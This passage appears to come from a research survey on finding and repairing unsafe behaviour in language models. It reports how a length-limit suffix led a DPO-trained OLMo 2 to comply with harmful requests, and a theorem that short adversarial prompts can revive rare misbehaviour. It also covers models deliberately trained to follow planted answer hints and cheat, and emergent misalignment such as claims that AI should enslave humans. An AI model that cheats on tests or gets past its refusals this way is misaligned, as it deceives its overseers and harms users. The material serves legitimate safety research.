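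Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, measure rare behaviour across a distribution of prompts without access to the weights. They break a rare event into a series of more common ones. If 10% of prompts produce answers longer than 1,000 tokens, 10% of those answers exceed 2,000, and 10% of those exceed 4,000, then 1 in 1,000 prompts produces an answer longer than 4,000 tokens. The method needs a graded measure of severity, and they applied it to overlong and repetitive answers. The prompts are artificial strings of tokens, so the results can be used to compare models but not to estimate rates in everyday use.

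### When a small remaining probability is enough for an attacker

RePULSe and RL with a KL penalty make bad outputs rarer but don't reduce their probability to zero. In *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) prove that, under certain assumptions, an attacker can bring such behaviour back with a suitable prompt, however rare it has become. This is the theoretical work that Microsoft's red team cites.

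The theorem treats the model as a mixture of a badly behaved component $P_-$ and a well-behaved one $P_+$:

$$P = w\,P_- + (1-w)\,P_+, \qquad w > 0.$$

Every sentence has a behaviour score between −1 and 1. The first assumption is that $P_-$ has an average score of at most some negative number $\gamma$, whatever text comes before. The second is that the components are distinguishable. In text written by $P_-$, each new sentence must have a log-probability under $P_-$ that is higher, by more than $d$ on average, than under $P_+$. Then for any small $\epsilon$ there is a prompt of

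$$\frac{1}{d}\left(\log\frac{1}{w} + \log\frac{1}{\epsilon} + \log 4\right)$$

sentences that brings the whole model's average score below $\gamma + \epsilon$.

The attacker builds the prompt from sentences typical of $P_-$. Each sentence multiplies the odds that the text comes from $P_-$ by about $e^d$. If $w$ is one in a million and $d = 5$, the odds are about 3 to 1 after three sentences and almost 500 to 1 after four.

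Because the length depends on the logarithm of $w$, making the bad component rarer helps little against an attacker. With $d = 5$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$, the formula gives 3.5 sentences for a weight of one in a million and 4.9 for one in a billion. This thousandfold reduction would be a large improvement for ordinary users, but an attacker would need only one or two more sentences.

The theorem assumes more than a nonzero probability of bad output. Suppose a model inserts an insult into one sentence in a million at random, whatever came before. The probability of an unbroken run of insults shrinks towards zero as the run gets longer, so the model has no component of fixed weight that keeps behaving badly. The theorem therefore does not apply to it, and no prompt would make it more abusive. How closely real models resemble a mixture is an empirical question.

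Wolf and colleagues tested this with Llama-2-13B-chat. They could not extract a bad component from the model, so they fine-tuned a copy to show the unwanted behaviour and prompted the chat model with the copy's sentences. The chat model's behaviour turned negative after about three sentences, roughly as the theory predicted. They estimated that $d$ was about five times larger for the chat model than for the version without safety training. They conjecture that RL from human feedback makes bad behaviour rarer but also easier to distinguish from good behaviour, which would shorten the prompt an attacker needs.

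## OLMo 2: tracing a harmful habit to its training examples

The repairs described so far mostly train a model against its unsafe outputs. If the original training data are available, a team can instead look for the examples that caused the behaviour, change them, and repeat that part of the training. In Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026), Frank Xiao and Santiago Aranguri did this with OLMo 2 7B, an open-weight model from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). Goodfire, a company that develops tools for studying the inside of models, was reporting on its own method.

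### A word limit that unlocks refused requests

Ai2 trained OLMo 2 with SFT and then with DPO, and published a checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) from each stage. When asked to write a message spreading false information about a competitor, both checkpoints refused. When the request ended with "(no more than 50 words)", the SFT checkpoint still refused in all 100 samples, but the DPO checkpoint complied in 95. Goodfire uses the term "distractor" for an added instruction like this about length, tone or format.

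Goodfire noticed the pattern in LMSYS-Chat-1M, a large collection of real chatbot conversations. It tested 120 such prompts from the collection, sampled 100 answers to each, and used GPT-5-mini to judge the answers. The rate of harmful answers rose sharply between the SFT and DPO checkpoints, but only when the distractor was present. The rise was larger in OLMo 2 32B.

Most tests of data attribution, the search for the training examples behind a behaviour, use planted examples. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) mixed harmful and backdoored examples into the training data because in real data nobody knows which examples are responsible. Nobody had planted the behaviour in OLMo 2, so Goodfire could check its answer only by changing the data and training again.

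### Scoring the preference pairs

OLMo 2's DPO dataset contains about 378,000 preference pairs. For each prompt, Ai2 collected answers from several models in a pool of 20, and GPT-4o graded them. The highest-graded answer became the preferred one, and another, chosen at random, became the rejected one. If GPT-4o gave its highest grade to an answer that complied with a harmful request, a refusal could end up as the rejected answer.

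To find such pairs, Goodfire first collected clean examples of the behaviour. It had Grok 4 write 8,000 harmful requests, then sampled answers from both checkpoints with and without added distractors. It kept the 150 requests for which only the DPO checkpoint gave harmful answers, and only when a distractor was added.

Goodfire then ran the SFT checkpoint on both models' answers to each of these requests and recorded its activations in layer 20. Write $\bar h(x,y)$ for the average activation vector over answer $y$ to prompt $x$. The probe is the average difference between the DPO model's harmful answers and the SFT model's refusals:

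$$v = \frac{1}{150}\sum_{i=1}^{150}\Big(\bar h(x_i, y_i^{\text{DPO}}) - \bar h(x_i, y_i^{\text{SFT}})\Big).$$

For each training pair, Goodfire computed the corresponding difference between the preferred and rejected answers, and compared its direction with that of the probe:

$$d = \bar h(x,y^+) - \bar h(x,y^-), \qquad s = \frac{\langle v, d\rangle}{\|v\|\,\|d\|}.$$

The score $s$ is the cosine similarity of the two vectors, which is negative when they point in roughly opposite directions. Suppose activations had only two coordinates, one for compliance with a harmful request and one for length, and the probe were (3, 1).

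| Training pair | Difference $d$ | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred answer complies, rejected answer refuses | (4, 0) | 0.95 |
| Harmless request, preferred answer is longer | (0, 2) | 0.32 |
| Preferred answer refuses, rejected answer complies | (−3, 1) | −0.80 |

The highest score for a real pair was 0.59. The prompt in that pair was a request for a comic trading card showing a real American football player in a crude scene, and the preferred answer complied while the rejected one refused. The lowest score, −0.63, went to a pair that rewarded refusing to write exaggerated insults in a fantasy setting.

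The probe seems to measure compliance more than harm. One of the five lowest-scoring pairs rewarded a refusal to write a sarcastic critique of a children's television programme, which most people would consider over-refusal.

Goodfire also added the probe vector to the SFT checkpoint's activations. The model then gave harmful answers far more often when requests had a distractor, but hardly more often when they didn't. This suggests that the probe captured the specific behaviour. It also shows that the SFT model could already comply with harmful requests, so DPO made an existing ability easier to trigger.

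### Removing pairs, swapping answers and dropping sources

Goodfire changed the DPO dataset in three ways and reran DPO from the SFT checkpoint after each change. The reductions below are relative to a model retrained on the unchanged data.

| Change to the data | Fall in harmful answers | Other measured effects |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the 30,000 highest-scoring pairs | 63% | No noticeable change in maths or instruction following; slightly more over-refusal |
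| Swap the preferred and rejected answers in those pairs | 78% | Slightly worse at maths; slightly more over-refusal |
| Remove every pair with an answer from any of four source models | 84% | No significant change in maths |

The maths test was GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and the over-refusal test was XSTest. Goodfire reports in its main text that filtering did not hurt performance on XSTest, but its appendix reports a slight increase in over-refusal.

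If the preferred answer complies and the rejected one refuses, deleting the pair removes a reward for complying, while swapping the two answers also adds a reward for refusing. The extra 15 percentage points therefore probably come from new safety training, much like the red team's additions to Phi-3's data.

The 84% figure is harder to compare with the other two. Goodfire used four scoring methods to find the models whose preferred answers appeared most often among the 3,000 highest-scoring pairs. Each method identified a different set of four models, and 84% is the best of the four results. It came from a version of the probe that compares each pair separately with all 150 difference vectors and keeps the highest similarity. Dropping whole models can also remove much more data. If all 20 models had contributed equally, dropping four would remove about 37% of the pairs, compared with 8%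 for the 30,000 pairs in the first row.

### Is the probe better and cheaper?

Goodfire compared the probe with two other ways of ranking the pairs. In the first, GPT-5-mini scored the toxicity of both answers in each pair, and Goodfire ranked the pairs by the difference. The second adapted LESS, a gradient-based method. It computes the direction in which training on each pair would push the model's weights, then ranks the pairs by how closely this matches the direction that would make the 150 harmful answers more likely.

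Of the three methods, the probe produced the largest reduction when Goodfire removed 30,000 pairs. When Goodfire removed only 3,000, the smallest number tested, both alternatives did better. Scoring the whole dataset with the probe took 12 hours on an H100 GPU and cost about $30. The gradient method took 128 hours and cost about $320, and GPT-5-mini cost $500.

These costs exclude building the probe. That required sampling 100 answers to each of 8,000 requests, with and without distractors and from two checkpoints, which gives 3.2 million answers for GPT-5-mini to score. The $500 ranking covered about 756,000 answers, so at the same price per answer this step would have cost about $2,100. The gradient method needs the same 150 examples as the probe, but the judge doesn't, so the judge may be the cheapest option for a single behaviour. The probe makes more sense when someone wants to scan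 many datasets for the same behaviour or can build it from fewer samples.

Gradient methods have also become cheaper. In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) computed gradients for only the last four blocks of a 0.6-billion-parameter model. They processed all 939,343 examples of Tulu 3, a public SFT dataset, in about an hour on eight H100s, which would cost about $20 at Goodfire's price.

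Reddy and colleagues removed the 20% of examples whose gradients best matched those of unsafe answers, then trained three small models on the rest. Attacks with automatically optimised suffixes succeeded less often against all three. For Qwen 3 1.7B, the success rate fell from 47.7% to 37%, whereas removing the 20% that a judge model rated least safe left it at 47.3%. Many of the removed examples looked harmless, including maths solutions with Python error messages. The researchers don't claim to know why these would weaken safety.

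*Concept Influence* (2026) also found that methods based on directions in a model's activations match or outperform traditional attribution and are much easier to scale. In one experiment, Qwen2.5-7B trained on the "safest" 5% of a dataset followed instructions as well as a model trained on all of it, and scored much lower on a measure of "evil" behaviour.

### When filtering works

*Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, by Rosser and Lee, is the nearest thing to an independent test of Goodfire's approach. They trained OLMo 3 7B on 25,000 SFT examples and studied seven behaviours, such as using bold text and telling users that their feelings are valid. They ranked the examples with probes, a judge model, gradients and a method inspired by Goodfire's, then removed the top 10% or 25% and retrained. For most behaviours, this worked no better than removing examples at random.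 Removing the top 10% didn't make the model tell users that their feelings are valid any less often, even though only about 0.2% of the examples combined "valid" with words like "feelings".

Refusal was the exception, because removing the examples that the probe or judge ranked highest made the model refuse less, and adding them to a coding-only dataset made it refuse more. Training on coding problems alone produced most of the other behaviours, but not refusal. Rosser and Lee suspect that the model had already learned most of these other behaviours as part of a general assistant character, which almost any chat training brings out. Refusal seems to depend more on particular examples, so OLMo 2's failure is a favourable case for Goodfire's method.

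They also ran a test in which they knew which examples were harmful. They mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 harmless ones, which made a model give misaligned answers to unrelated questions 18.7% of the time. Removing the 6,000 examples that the judge ranked highest cut this to 0%, compared with 2.7% for the probe, 6.1% for the Goodfire-inspired method, 12.2% for the gradient method and 13.9% for random removal. The judge may have done best because anyone can recognise bad financial advice by reading it. Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* reports that filtering SFT data often works surprisingly poorly.

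Filtering also achieves less when nearly every example contributes to the problem. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) trained OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 examples of bad career advice. About 45% of its answers to general questions were then misaligned. Removing the most influential 20% of examples lowered this share to about 40%, while removing a random 20% hardly changed it. Training on a random 5% of the examples produced roughly the full effect.

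Changing what the examples teach can work better than deleting them. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied refusals in OLMo 2 7B using influence functions, which estimate how a model's behaviour would change if one training example counted slightly more. They then changed 2.5% of the model's supervised fine-tuning data. On harmful jailbreak prompts, the model trained on unmodified data had a safety score of 0.792 out of 1. Deleting the examples estimated to weaken refusals most gave 0.784. Rewriting answers as explicit refusals gave 0.880 when applied to the examples estimated to strengthen refusals most, but only 0.795 when applied to random examples.

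This increased over-refusal much more than swapping answers did in Goodfire's experiment. The score on XSTest, where higher means less over-refusal, fell from 0.516 to 0.252. Luo and colleagues suggest that their examples of safe refusals were too broad. Goodfire's probe targeted one narrow pattern, which may be why its interventions increased over-refusal only slightly.

### Finding behaviours nobody has named

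Goodfire built the probe to find a behaviour it already knew about, but it also tried to find unwanted behaviours without a description of them. It took random prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M, computed the difference between the DPO and SFT models' answers to each, and compared these differences with those of random training pairs.

The result is a table of similarities with a row for each prompt and a column for each pair. Ward's method, a standard clustering algorithm, reorders the rows and columns so that similar ones are next to each other. It starts with every item in its own group and repeatedly merges the two groups whose combination adds least to the variation within groups. A person can then read the prompts and pairs in each block of the reordered table.

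One block contained changes in formatting and another contained longer greetings. Two contained harmful requests that the SFT model refused and the DPO model answered. The training pairs rewarded compliance in one of these two blocks and refusal in the other, where the DPO model did the opposite of what the pairs were meant to teach. Goodfire doesn't claim that clustering alone would have identified the role of distractors, because many of the harmful prompts had no distractors.

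A larger Goodfire team developed the idea further in *Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026). They used sparse autoencoders, networks that break a model's activations into many features that often correspond to recognisable concepts. They compared the features of preferred and rejected answers to predict what DPO would change before running it. The predictions explained about 90% of the variation in the changes they later measured for broad features of the answers, and 58% for changes tied to particular kinds of prompt.

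They studied Dolci, the dataset of about 260,000 preference pairs that Ai2 made for OLMo 3, and found that, as with OLMo 2, DPO made models from several families comply with more harmful requests. *Where Do LLM Values Come From?* likewise found that safety-related values in OLMo 3 7B became stronger during SFT and weaker during DPO.

The search also found behaviours that developers would be unlikely to test for. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* describes a cluster of fan-fiction requests in which characters relax in a pond and pass gas, killing the fish. The preferred answers contained the scene and the rejected ones were refusals, and after DPO the model wrote such stories enthusiastically. Another cluster led the model to add links, almost all of them invented, to its answers on sensitive topics.

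Finding these behaviours was easier than removing them. Bhalla and colleagues tried to reduce four narrow behaviours, and only the fall in invented links was statistically significant. After they filtered questionable fan fiction out of the DPO data, DPO still made the model write somewhat more of it. The behaviour had another source in OLMo's earlier SFT data, which contained a much larger cluster of similar stories. For refusals, filtering worked less consistently than subtracting a score for the unwanted concept from the training reward. Goodfire has a commercial interest in the results because it is building these techniques into Silico, a product it sells to model developers.

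### Removing a cause, and what it takes

Further training on a finished model adds to the faulty training without removing it. The earlier studies of DPO found that this can leave the unwanted ability largely intact and easy to reactivate. Filtering the data and retraining produces a model that never trained on the flagged pairs, so there is less to correct. This may make the repair more durable, although Goodfire's results don't establish that. More than a third of the harmful answers remained after filtering, so the flagged pairs were not the only cause. The model also kept the ability to comply with harmful requests, which it had before DPO.

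The repair requires the preference data, the checkpoint from before DPO, the training recipe and enough computing power to repeat the training. Ai2 (2026) explains that its releases include everything except the computing power, and that this allowed Goodfire to change one part of the process and compare the result with the official checkpoints. Most developers of open-weight models publish the final weights and sometimes a base model, but not the preference data or the checkpoint from before DPO. Outsiders who find a similar habit in one of those models can't trace it to its training examples and have to repair the finished model instead.

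## Fine-tuned models that lost their refusals: repair with one example

Sometimes people have to repair a model that they damaged themselves by fine-tuning it. Suppose a company downloads Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight chat model, and trains it on harmless data to summarise conversations. The company then runs a safety test and finds that the model answers many harmful requests that the original refused.

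Fine-tuned models often lose their refusals. In *HyperSafe*, Aliev, Hinojosa and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct separately on 12 harmless datasets, including news classification, trivia questions and competition maths. The original model gave harmful answers to 4.0% of 700 test requests. The rate rose in all 12 fine-tuned versions, to between 8.6% after maths training and 41.7% after training on science questions. Citing earlier research, they suggest that refusals may depend heavily on the first few tokens of an answer. If so, a model that has learned to start every output with a summary or a solution may no longer start its answer to a harmful request with "I'm sorry".

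### Eleven public derivatives

Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, tested fine-tuned models that other people had published on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open-weight models. They chose well-documented ones based on two small models, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen3-1.7B, and compared them with the developers' own chat versions on 15 public benchmarks. The table shows changes in two scores, each out of 100. The safety score rises when a model complies with fewer harmful requests, and the second rises when it refuses fewer harmless ones.

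| Derivative | Purpose of the fine-tuning | Safety | Harmless requests accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| *From Llama-3.2-1B* | | | |
| Aegis-SFT-DPO | Conversation, using content-safety data | −14.2 | −0.8 |
| Instruct-v2-FC | Calling software functions | −5.7 | −1.7 |
| code-instruct | Writing code | −3.1 | +12.6 |
| CyberXP | Assessing cyber threats | −2.0 | +10.3 |
| Abliterated | Removing refusals on purpose | −1.9 | −2.0 |
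| APIGen-FC | Calling software functions | −1.1 | −0.9 |
| Vikhr-Instruct | Step-by-step answers | +6.2 | −0.5 |
| *From Qwen3-1.7B* | | | |
| Sushi-Coder | Competitive programming | −13.5 | −9.0 |
| hh_harmful | Imitating harmful answers | −2.7 | −18.6 |
| DynaGuard | Checking text against rules | +0.5 | −23.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-FC | Using tools | +18.5 | −29.7 |

Sushi-Coder fits the company's situation best, since training on programming exercises lowered its safety by 13.5 points. The Qwen derivative trained to use tools instead complied with fewer harmful requests, but it also refused many more harmless ones.

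Aegis-SFT-DPO, apparently the worst case in the Llama group, may never have had Meta's refusals. Han and Takahashi measured how much one weight matrix in each derivative differed from the one in the Llama chat model. The difference was 18.3% for Aegis-SFT-DPO and code-instruct, the same as for Meta's base model, which was not trained to follow instructions. For the other five, it was between 0.9% and 3.8%. The two outliers therefore probably started from the base model. Without them, the Llama derivatives lost 0.9 points of safety on average. The published average loss of 4.9 points includes both of them and the base model. The Qwen derivatives gained 0.7 points on average.

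These scores are also rough. Three judge models labelled each answer, and all three agreed on only 22.4% of answers. Oddly, a model whose maker deliberately removed its refusals lost only 1.9 points. The survey shows that harmless fine-tuning can damage safety in published models, and that a model's stated purpose is a poor guide to whether this has happened. It doesn't show how common the damage is, because Han and Takahashi did not choose the models at random.

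### One question and one refusal

Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Safety at One Shot*, repaired models like these by training them on a single example. In the example, the user asks, "How can I bypass system security checks?", and the assistant declines and tells the user to follow security guidelines. They used ordinary SFT with ten passes over this exchange, which takes a minute or two on a GPU.

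They chose the example from 256 harmful requests in 11 categories, each paired with a refusal written by Llama-2-7B-Chat. Let $p_0$ be the original chat model, $p_*$ the damaged fine-tuned model, and $p_w$ the model that results from training $p_*$ on a selection $w$ of examples. Apart from a small regularisation term, the best selection minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \text{harmful}}\, D_{\text{KL}}(p_0 \,\|\, p_w) \;+\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \text{task}}\, D_{\text{KL}}(p_* \,\|\, p_w).$$

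The first term rewards responding to harmful requests as the original model did, and the second rewards performing the new task as the fine-tuned model does. An exact search would take a lot of compute because every candidate selection requires its own training run, so the study used an approximate method. Other users don't need to repeat the search, since the same example worked on every model tested.

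Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned three recent chat models in several ways that weakened their refusals, and then repaired them. Each cell below gives the percentage of harmful requests that the model answered after the fine-tuning and after the repair.

| Fine-tuning data | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 1.5 | 23.6 | 12.1 |
| Database queries | 18.5 → 0.0 | 34.5 → 17.0 | 27.0 → 9.7 |
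| Maths problems | 7.6 → 0.0 | 29.4 → 16.4 | 14.5 → 9.1 |
| Conversation summaries | 30.9 → 0.0 | 45.2 → 18.5 | 33.9 → 10.3 |
| 100 harmful answers | 95.5 → 0.0 | 98.5 → 16.4 | 98.8 → 10.0 |
| Summaries and 100 harmful answers | 99.1 → 0.0 | 98.5 → 17.0 | 99.1 → 10.6 |

The repair brought every model below its original rate, and no task score fell by more than 0.3 points. It worked almost as well after 1,000 harmful training examples. It even worked when the damaging data contained the repair example's question paired with a harmful answer.

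The choice of example matters somewhat. A damaged Llama-2-7B-Chat answered 95.2% of harmful requests. Fine-tuning it on one refusal to write malware reduced this to 16.4%, and using a refusal to give personal financial advice reduced it to 15.2%. Refusals of vague requests, such as "How can I cause damage?", reduced it to 0.3% or less. Using more examples added little safety and lowered task scores.

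### A second test found large losses

Aliev and colleagues tried the one-example repair on their own 12 harmless fine-tunes of Llama-3-8B and on 12 of Qwen2-7B. It again made harmful answers much rarer. On HEx-PHI, one set of harmful requests, their average rate fell from 22.2% to 2.3% for Llama and from 30.8% to 6.6% for Qwen. But average task accuracy also fell, from 69.3% to 54.0% for Llama and from 73.0% to 66.6% for Qwen.

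Six of the 12 Llama models stayed within 2.5 points of their earlier accuracy, but the other six lost between 5 and 68 points, including all three trained on general instructions. The model trained on science questions dropped from 86.6% to 18.8%. That is below the 25% expected from random guessing among four options, so the model had probably stopped giving usable answers to many questions, perhaps because it refused them.

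Aliev and colleagues were testing a competitor to their own method, and they don't describe how they set up the repair. Their models and fine-tuning data also differ from those of Zhang and colleagues. Still, their result means that nobody should assume the repair preserves performance on the task the model was fine-tuned for. Anyone using it should measure that performance again afterwards, especially if the task involves open-ended answers.

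### Why one example might be enough

Zhang and colleagues explain the result through the gradient, the direction in which an example pushes the weights. For one weight matrix, the gradient is itself a matrix. Singular value decomposition splits it into simple components, each with a strength $\sigma_i$, ordered from strongest to weakest. The share of the gradient's energy in the first $k$ components is

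$$\text{CER}(k) = \frac{\sum_{i \le k} \sigma_i^2}{\sum_i \sigma_i^2}.$$

If the strengths are 10, 3, 1 and 1, for example, the first component has 100/111 of the energy, or 90%. A matrix in a model of this size has thousands of components. For safety examples, the first 20 contained 86% to 95% of the energy, depending on the model.

Any short text produces a gradient with few components, whatever it is about, because each token adds only one simple component. In a more informative measurement, Zhang and colleagues compared the main directions in the gradient of one general refusal with those in the average gradient of all 256 examples. On a scale from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (the same directions), the overlap was between 0.85 and 0.94. One refusal therefore pushes the weights in much the same directions as a whole safety dataset. The paper gives no such figure for a harmless example, so some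 of the overlap may come from features that all chat training shares.

Editing the weights directly, using only the first 20 components, was also enough to restore refusals. The model still answered many harmful requests when the edit was less than 0.8 times the standard size, and it began to refuse harmless ones when the edit was more than 1.2 times that size.

Finally, they prove a bound on the number of training steps. If the loss curves sharply in only about $r$ directions, and certain standard conditions hold, the number of steps needed to bring the loss within $\varepsilon$ of its minimum grows in proportion to

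$$r \cdot \frac{\ell}{\mu} \cdot \log\frac{\mathcal{L}_0 - \mathcal{L}^*}{\varepsilon}.$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_0$ is the starting loss, $\mathcal{L}^*$ is the lowest possible loss, and $\ell$ and $\mu$ describe the shape of the loss. The number of parameters does not appear, which fits their finding that damaged Llama-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters all recovered within ten passes. But the theorem only covers how fast a model learns the repair example, not why learning to refuse a question about security checks makes the model refuse to help with fraud.

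### What the fine-tuning had removed

A model can't learn which requests are harmful from one short refusal. After the repair, Llama-3.1-8B declined to explain how to make a pipe bomb, although the example mentions neither weapons nor explosives. The model must already have represented the bomb request as similar to the one in the example. Most likely, fine-tuning left the model's ability to recognise harmful requests mostly intact but made it less likely to refuse them.

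The wording of the new refusal supports the conclusion that the repaired model had learned a new way to refuse and applied it to requests it could already recognise. The original Llama had called bomb-making illegal and dangerous. The repaired model gave a short apology and added "Please follow safety guidelines", which is almost identical to the last sentence of the repair example.

The rates after repair depended much more on the model than on the damage. Llama always returned to zero, while Mistral stayed between 16% and 19% and Qwen between 9% and 11%, close to their original rates. This also suggests that the example did not teach a new rule. If it had, there would be no obvious reason for each model to return to roughly its earlier rate.

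The example hardly needs to be a refusal. Zhang and colleagues tested an exchange from a public dataset in which the user says "Tell me something bad" and the assistant replies that it doesn't understand the question. This restored Llama to 0.0% and left Mistral at 19.6% and Qwen at 11.7%. The exchange contains almost no information about harm, so it can do little more than reactivate refusal behaviour the model already had.

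The repair may instead make the model decline anything that looks unusual. The unchanged scores on maths and database queries are evidence against the simplest version of this explanation, but maths problems are easy to distinguish from requests for a bomb. Harmless questions that resemble harmful ones would be a better test, but the paper doesn't report one.

All the models that Zhang and colleagues repaired had learned to refuse before they were damaged. Their result is therefore weak evidence about models that never learned to refuse, such as base models. A base model has been trained on a lot of text about crime and may well represent some requests as harmful, but it has no refusal behaviour for one example to reactivate. Fine-tuning would have to create that behaviour and connect it to the right requests, which would probably take a proper safety dataset, although a small experiment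 could settle the question.

### Repairs that keep the fine-tuned weights

Training on even one example changes the weights that perform the task. Three other methods leave the fine-tuned weights unchanged or add a change that the user can remove.

The Safety Direction Adapter of Han and Takahashi edits the weights through a small separate file that users can load or unload. It needs the original chat model and a few thousand prompts, but no training. In each layer of the chat model, the direction $v$ is the average activation on harmful prompts minus the average on harmless ones, scaled to length 1. The adapter adds $\lambda v v^\top W$ to certain weight matrices $W$, which multiplies the part of their output along $v$ by $1+\lambda$. With $\lambda = 0.2$, this raised the average safety score of the Llama derivatives by 8.5 points and left general ability unchanged, while acceptance of harmless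 requests fell by 2.1 points. Users can apply one adapter to every derivative of the same model, but three of the Llama derivatives got worse on average across the four areas tested. The untuned base model gained 6.1 points on the same average, so a direction taken from a model with refusals can help one without them.

HyperSafe, the method of Aliev and colleagues, adds a small network that reads the fine-tuned model's activations and scores each prompt. Prompts that score above a threshold get a refusal, and the fine-tuned model, which is unchanged, answers the rest. A second network takes under a minute to generate the small network's weights from the model's average activations on 50 task prompts. Each base model needs its own second network, trained using 18 fine-tuned versions and about 7,000 harmful examples. HyperSafe reduced average rates of harmful responses from between 19% and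 31% to 0.1% or less, and lowered task accuracy by 0.8 points for Llama and 0.2 for Qwen. The low rates suggest that damaged models still represent harmful requests differently from ordinary ones, although the added network may be partly responsible for telling them apart. Like any filter for open-weight models, HyperSafe has the weakness that users can leave it out.

A learned prefix is smaller still, at less than 5 MB compared with about 13 GB for a 7-billion-parameter model. In *Patching LLMs Like Software*, Arif, Murugesan and colleagues (2025) train 50 vectors that the software places before every prompt, as if they were extra words. They first train the prefix to imitate a safer reference model's answers through SFT, then to prefer those answers to the original model's through DPO. This requires only text from the reference model. For Llama-2-7B, the share of provocative prompts that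 led to at least one toxic answer in 25 attempts fell from 99.2% to 12.5%. For Llama-3-8B it fell less, from 98.3% to 45.8%, and perplexity rose from 8.0 to 14.4. The prefix leaves the model's weights unchanged but affects every answer while it is in use. Prefixes also combine badly. Averaging one against toxicity with one against gender bias brought the toxic share back to 100%.

### Testing the neighbourhood of a failure

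*PatchBench* (Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a repair also works on close variants of the prompt the model failed on, without affecting its responses to similar but harmless prompts.

They began with real failures. They kept 15,314 of the 27,870 prompts in 37 public datasets and sent them to eight open-weight models. A classifier picked out 6,380 answers that were unsafe and did what the user asked. For each model, a judge compared these answers in pairs to rank them by harmfulness, and the researchers read the top 200 and kept 50. This produced 400 verified failures, each with the prompt, the answer and the model that gave it.

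For each failure, another language model writes 29 related prompts. Suppose a model has explained how to get into a neighbour's house while the owner is away. The test then includes:

- 19 harmful variants, such as paraphrases, translations and misspellings of the same request
- 5 harmless prompts with the same structure, such as one about getting into your own house after losing the key
- 5 harmless prompts that reuse the alarming words, such as one about how common burglary is

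The first score is the share of the 20 harmful prompts, including the original, that the repaired model refuses. The second is the share of the 10 harmless prompts that it doesn't refuse. A model that learned to refuse only the original prompt would score 5% and 100%, and a model that refuses everything would score 100% and 0%. A good repair needs a high score on both. The second score doesn't measure the quality of answers, so a nonsensical answer to a harmless prompt still counts as a success if the classifier doesn't label it a refusal.

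Canesse and colleagues used this to test activation patching, here meaning changing a model's activations while it runs to make it refuse. They did not test fine-tuning. They found that methods that blocked most harmful variants could also make the model refuse many similar but harmless requests, even when its score on MMLU, the general multiple-choice exam, barely changed.

The same check would suit the one-example repair. Zhang and colleagues report that MMLU fell by only 0.02 points when they repaired a Llama-2 model trained on database queries. If fine-tuning behaves like activation patching in this respect, we can infer almost nothing from that figure about how the model responds to a worried homeowner who asks about burglars.

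### Copies that a repair cannot reach

If the company has already published its damaged summariser, it can't recall the downloaded copies. A repaired release helps only the users who switch to it.

In January 2026, according to Han and Takahashi, Hugging Face listed 845 fine-tuned versions of Llama-3.2-1B, 617 adapters, 25 merges with other models and 230 compressed copies. If Meta published a corrected version of the model, none of these would change. Their owners would have to redo their work on the new version or repair what they already had. A small adapter or prefix is easier to send them than a whole model, but they are free to ignore it. Han and Takahashi also warn that someone could reverse the sign of a safety adapter and use it to weaken refusals.

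Later users can also undo the repair with further training, even by accident. Fine-tuning the repaired summariser on another harmless dataset may weaken its refusals again, as the first one did.

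## Planted cheating and insecure code: whether suppression lasts

Ordinary fine-tuning can undo a repair to a model's behaviour, just as it can remove a chat model's refusals. He et al. trained two models to misbehave, repaired each with several methods, and then trained the repaired models further to measure how quickly each repair was lost.

Researchers use the term "model organism" for a model that someone has deliberately trained to misbehave, by analogy with the fruit flies and mice that biologists study. The experimenters know what the failure is, which data caused it and how the model behaved beforehand, whereas for most failures in released models at least some of this is unknown.

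### A model that follows planted hints

The first model organism cheats on questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam with up to ten options per question. In 1,600 of its 2,000 training examples, the prompt began with a hint pointing to a wrong option. Some hints looked like code from a marking program or a data field with the verified answer. Others were notes from "the system" or opinions from an authority, such as a Stanford professor.

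He and colleagues built the training answers from sound reasoning by GPT-5. Partway through the reasoning, they inserted sentences in which the model notices the hint, decides to follow it, and then carries on as if it were solving the problem. They changed the final answer to match the hint. The other 400 examples had no hint and kept their correct answers.

They tested the model on 200 held-out questions, with and without a hint to a wrong option. The exploit rate is the percentage of questions on which the hint makes the model switch to the planted answer, counting only those it gets right without the hint. After the training, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b got 91 questions right without the hint and switched on 64 of them, an exploit rate of 70.3%.

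The untouched gpt-oss-20b already switched on 30 of 115, or 26.1%. The training therefore strengthened a habit that the released model already had.

### How insecure code leads to bad advice

For the second model organism, they trained gpt-oss-20b on 6,000 exchanges in which a user asks for code and the assistant writes code with a security flaw without mentioning it. The model then gave misaligned answers 29.5% of the time to open-ended questions unrelated to code. For example, when a user says they are bored, such a model may suggest taking expired medicines.

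In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) call this effect emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on the same kind of data. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers to their test questions about 20% of the time, while the original model gave none. For example, the fine-tuned model claimed that AI should enslave humans, and suggested a hitman to a user who was fed up with their husband. The rate for fine-tuned GPT-4.1 was about 50%.

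Training on secure code did not have this effect. Neither did training on the same insecure code when the user in the training examples had asked for it, for example to teach a class about security. Betley and colleagues therefore suspect that the effect depends on the intent that the answers imply. Emergent misalignment differs from the loss of refusals. Models trained on insecure code usually still refuse explicitly harmful requests. Models trained to comply with harmful requests don't develop the wider misbehaviour.

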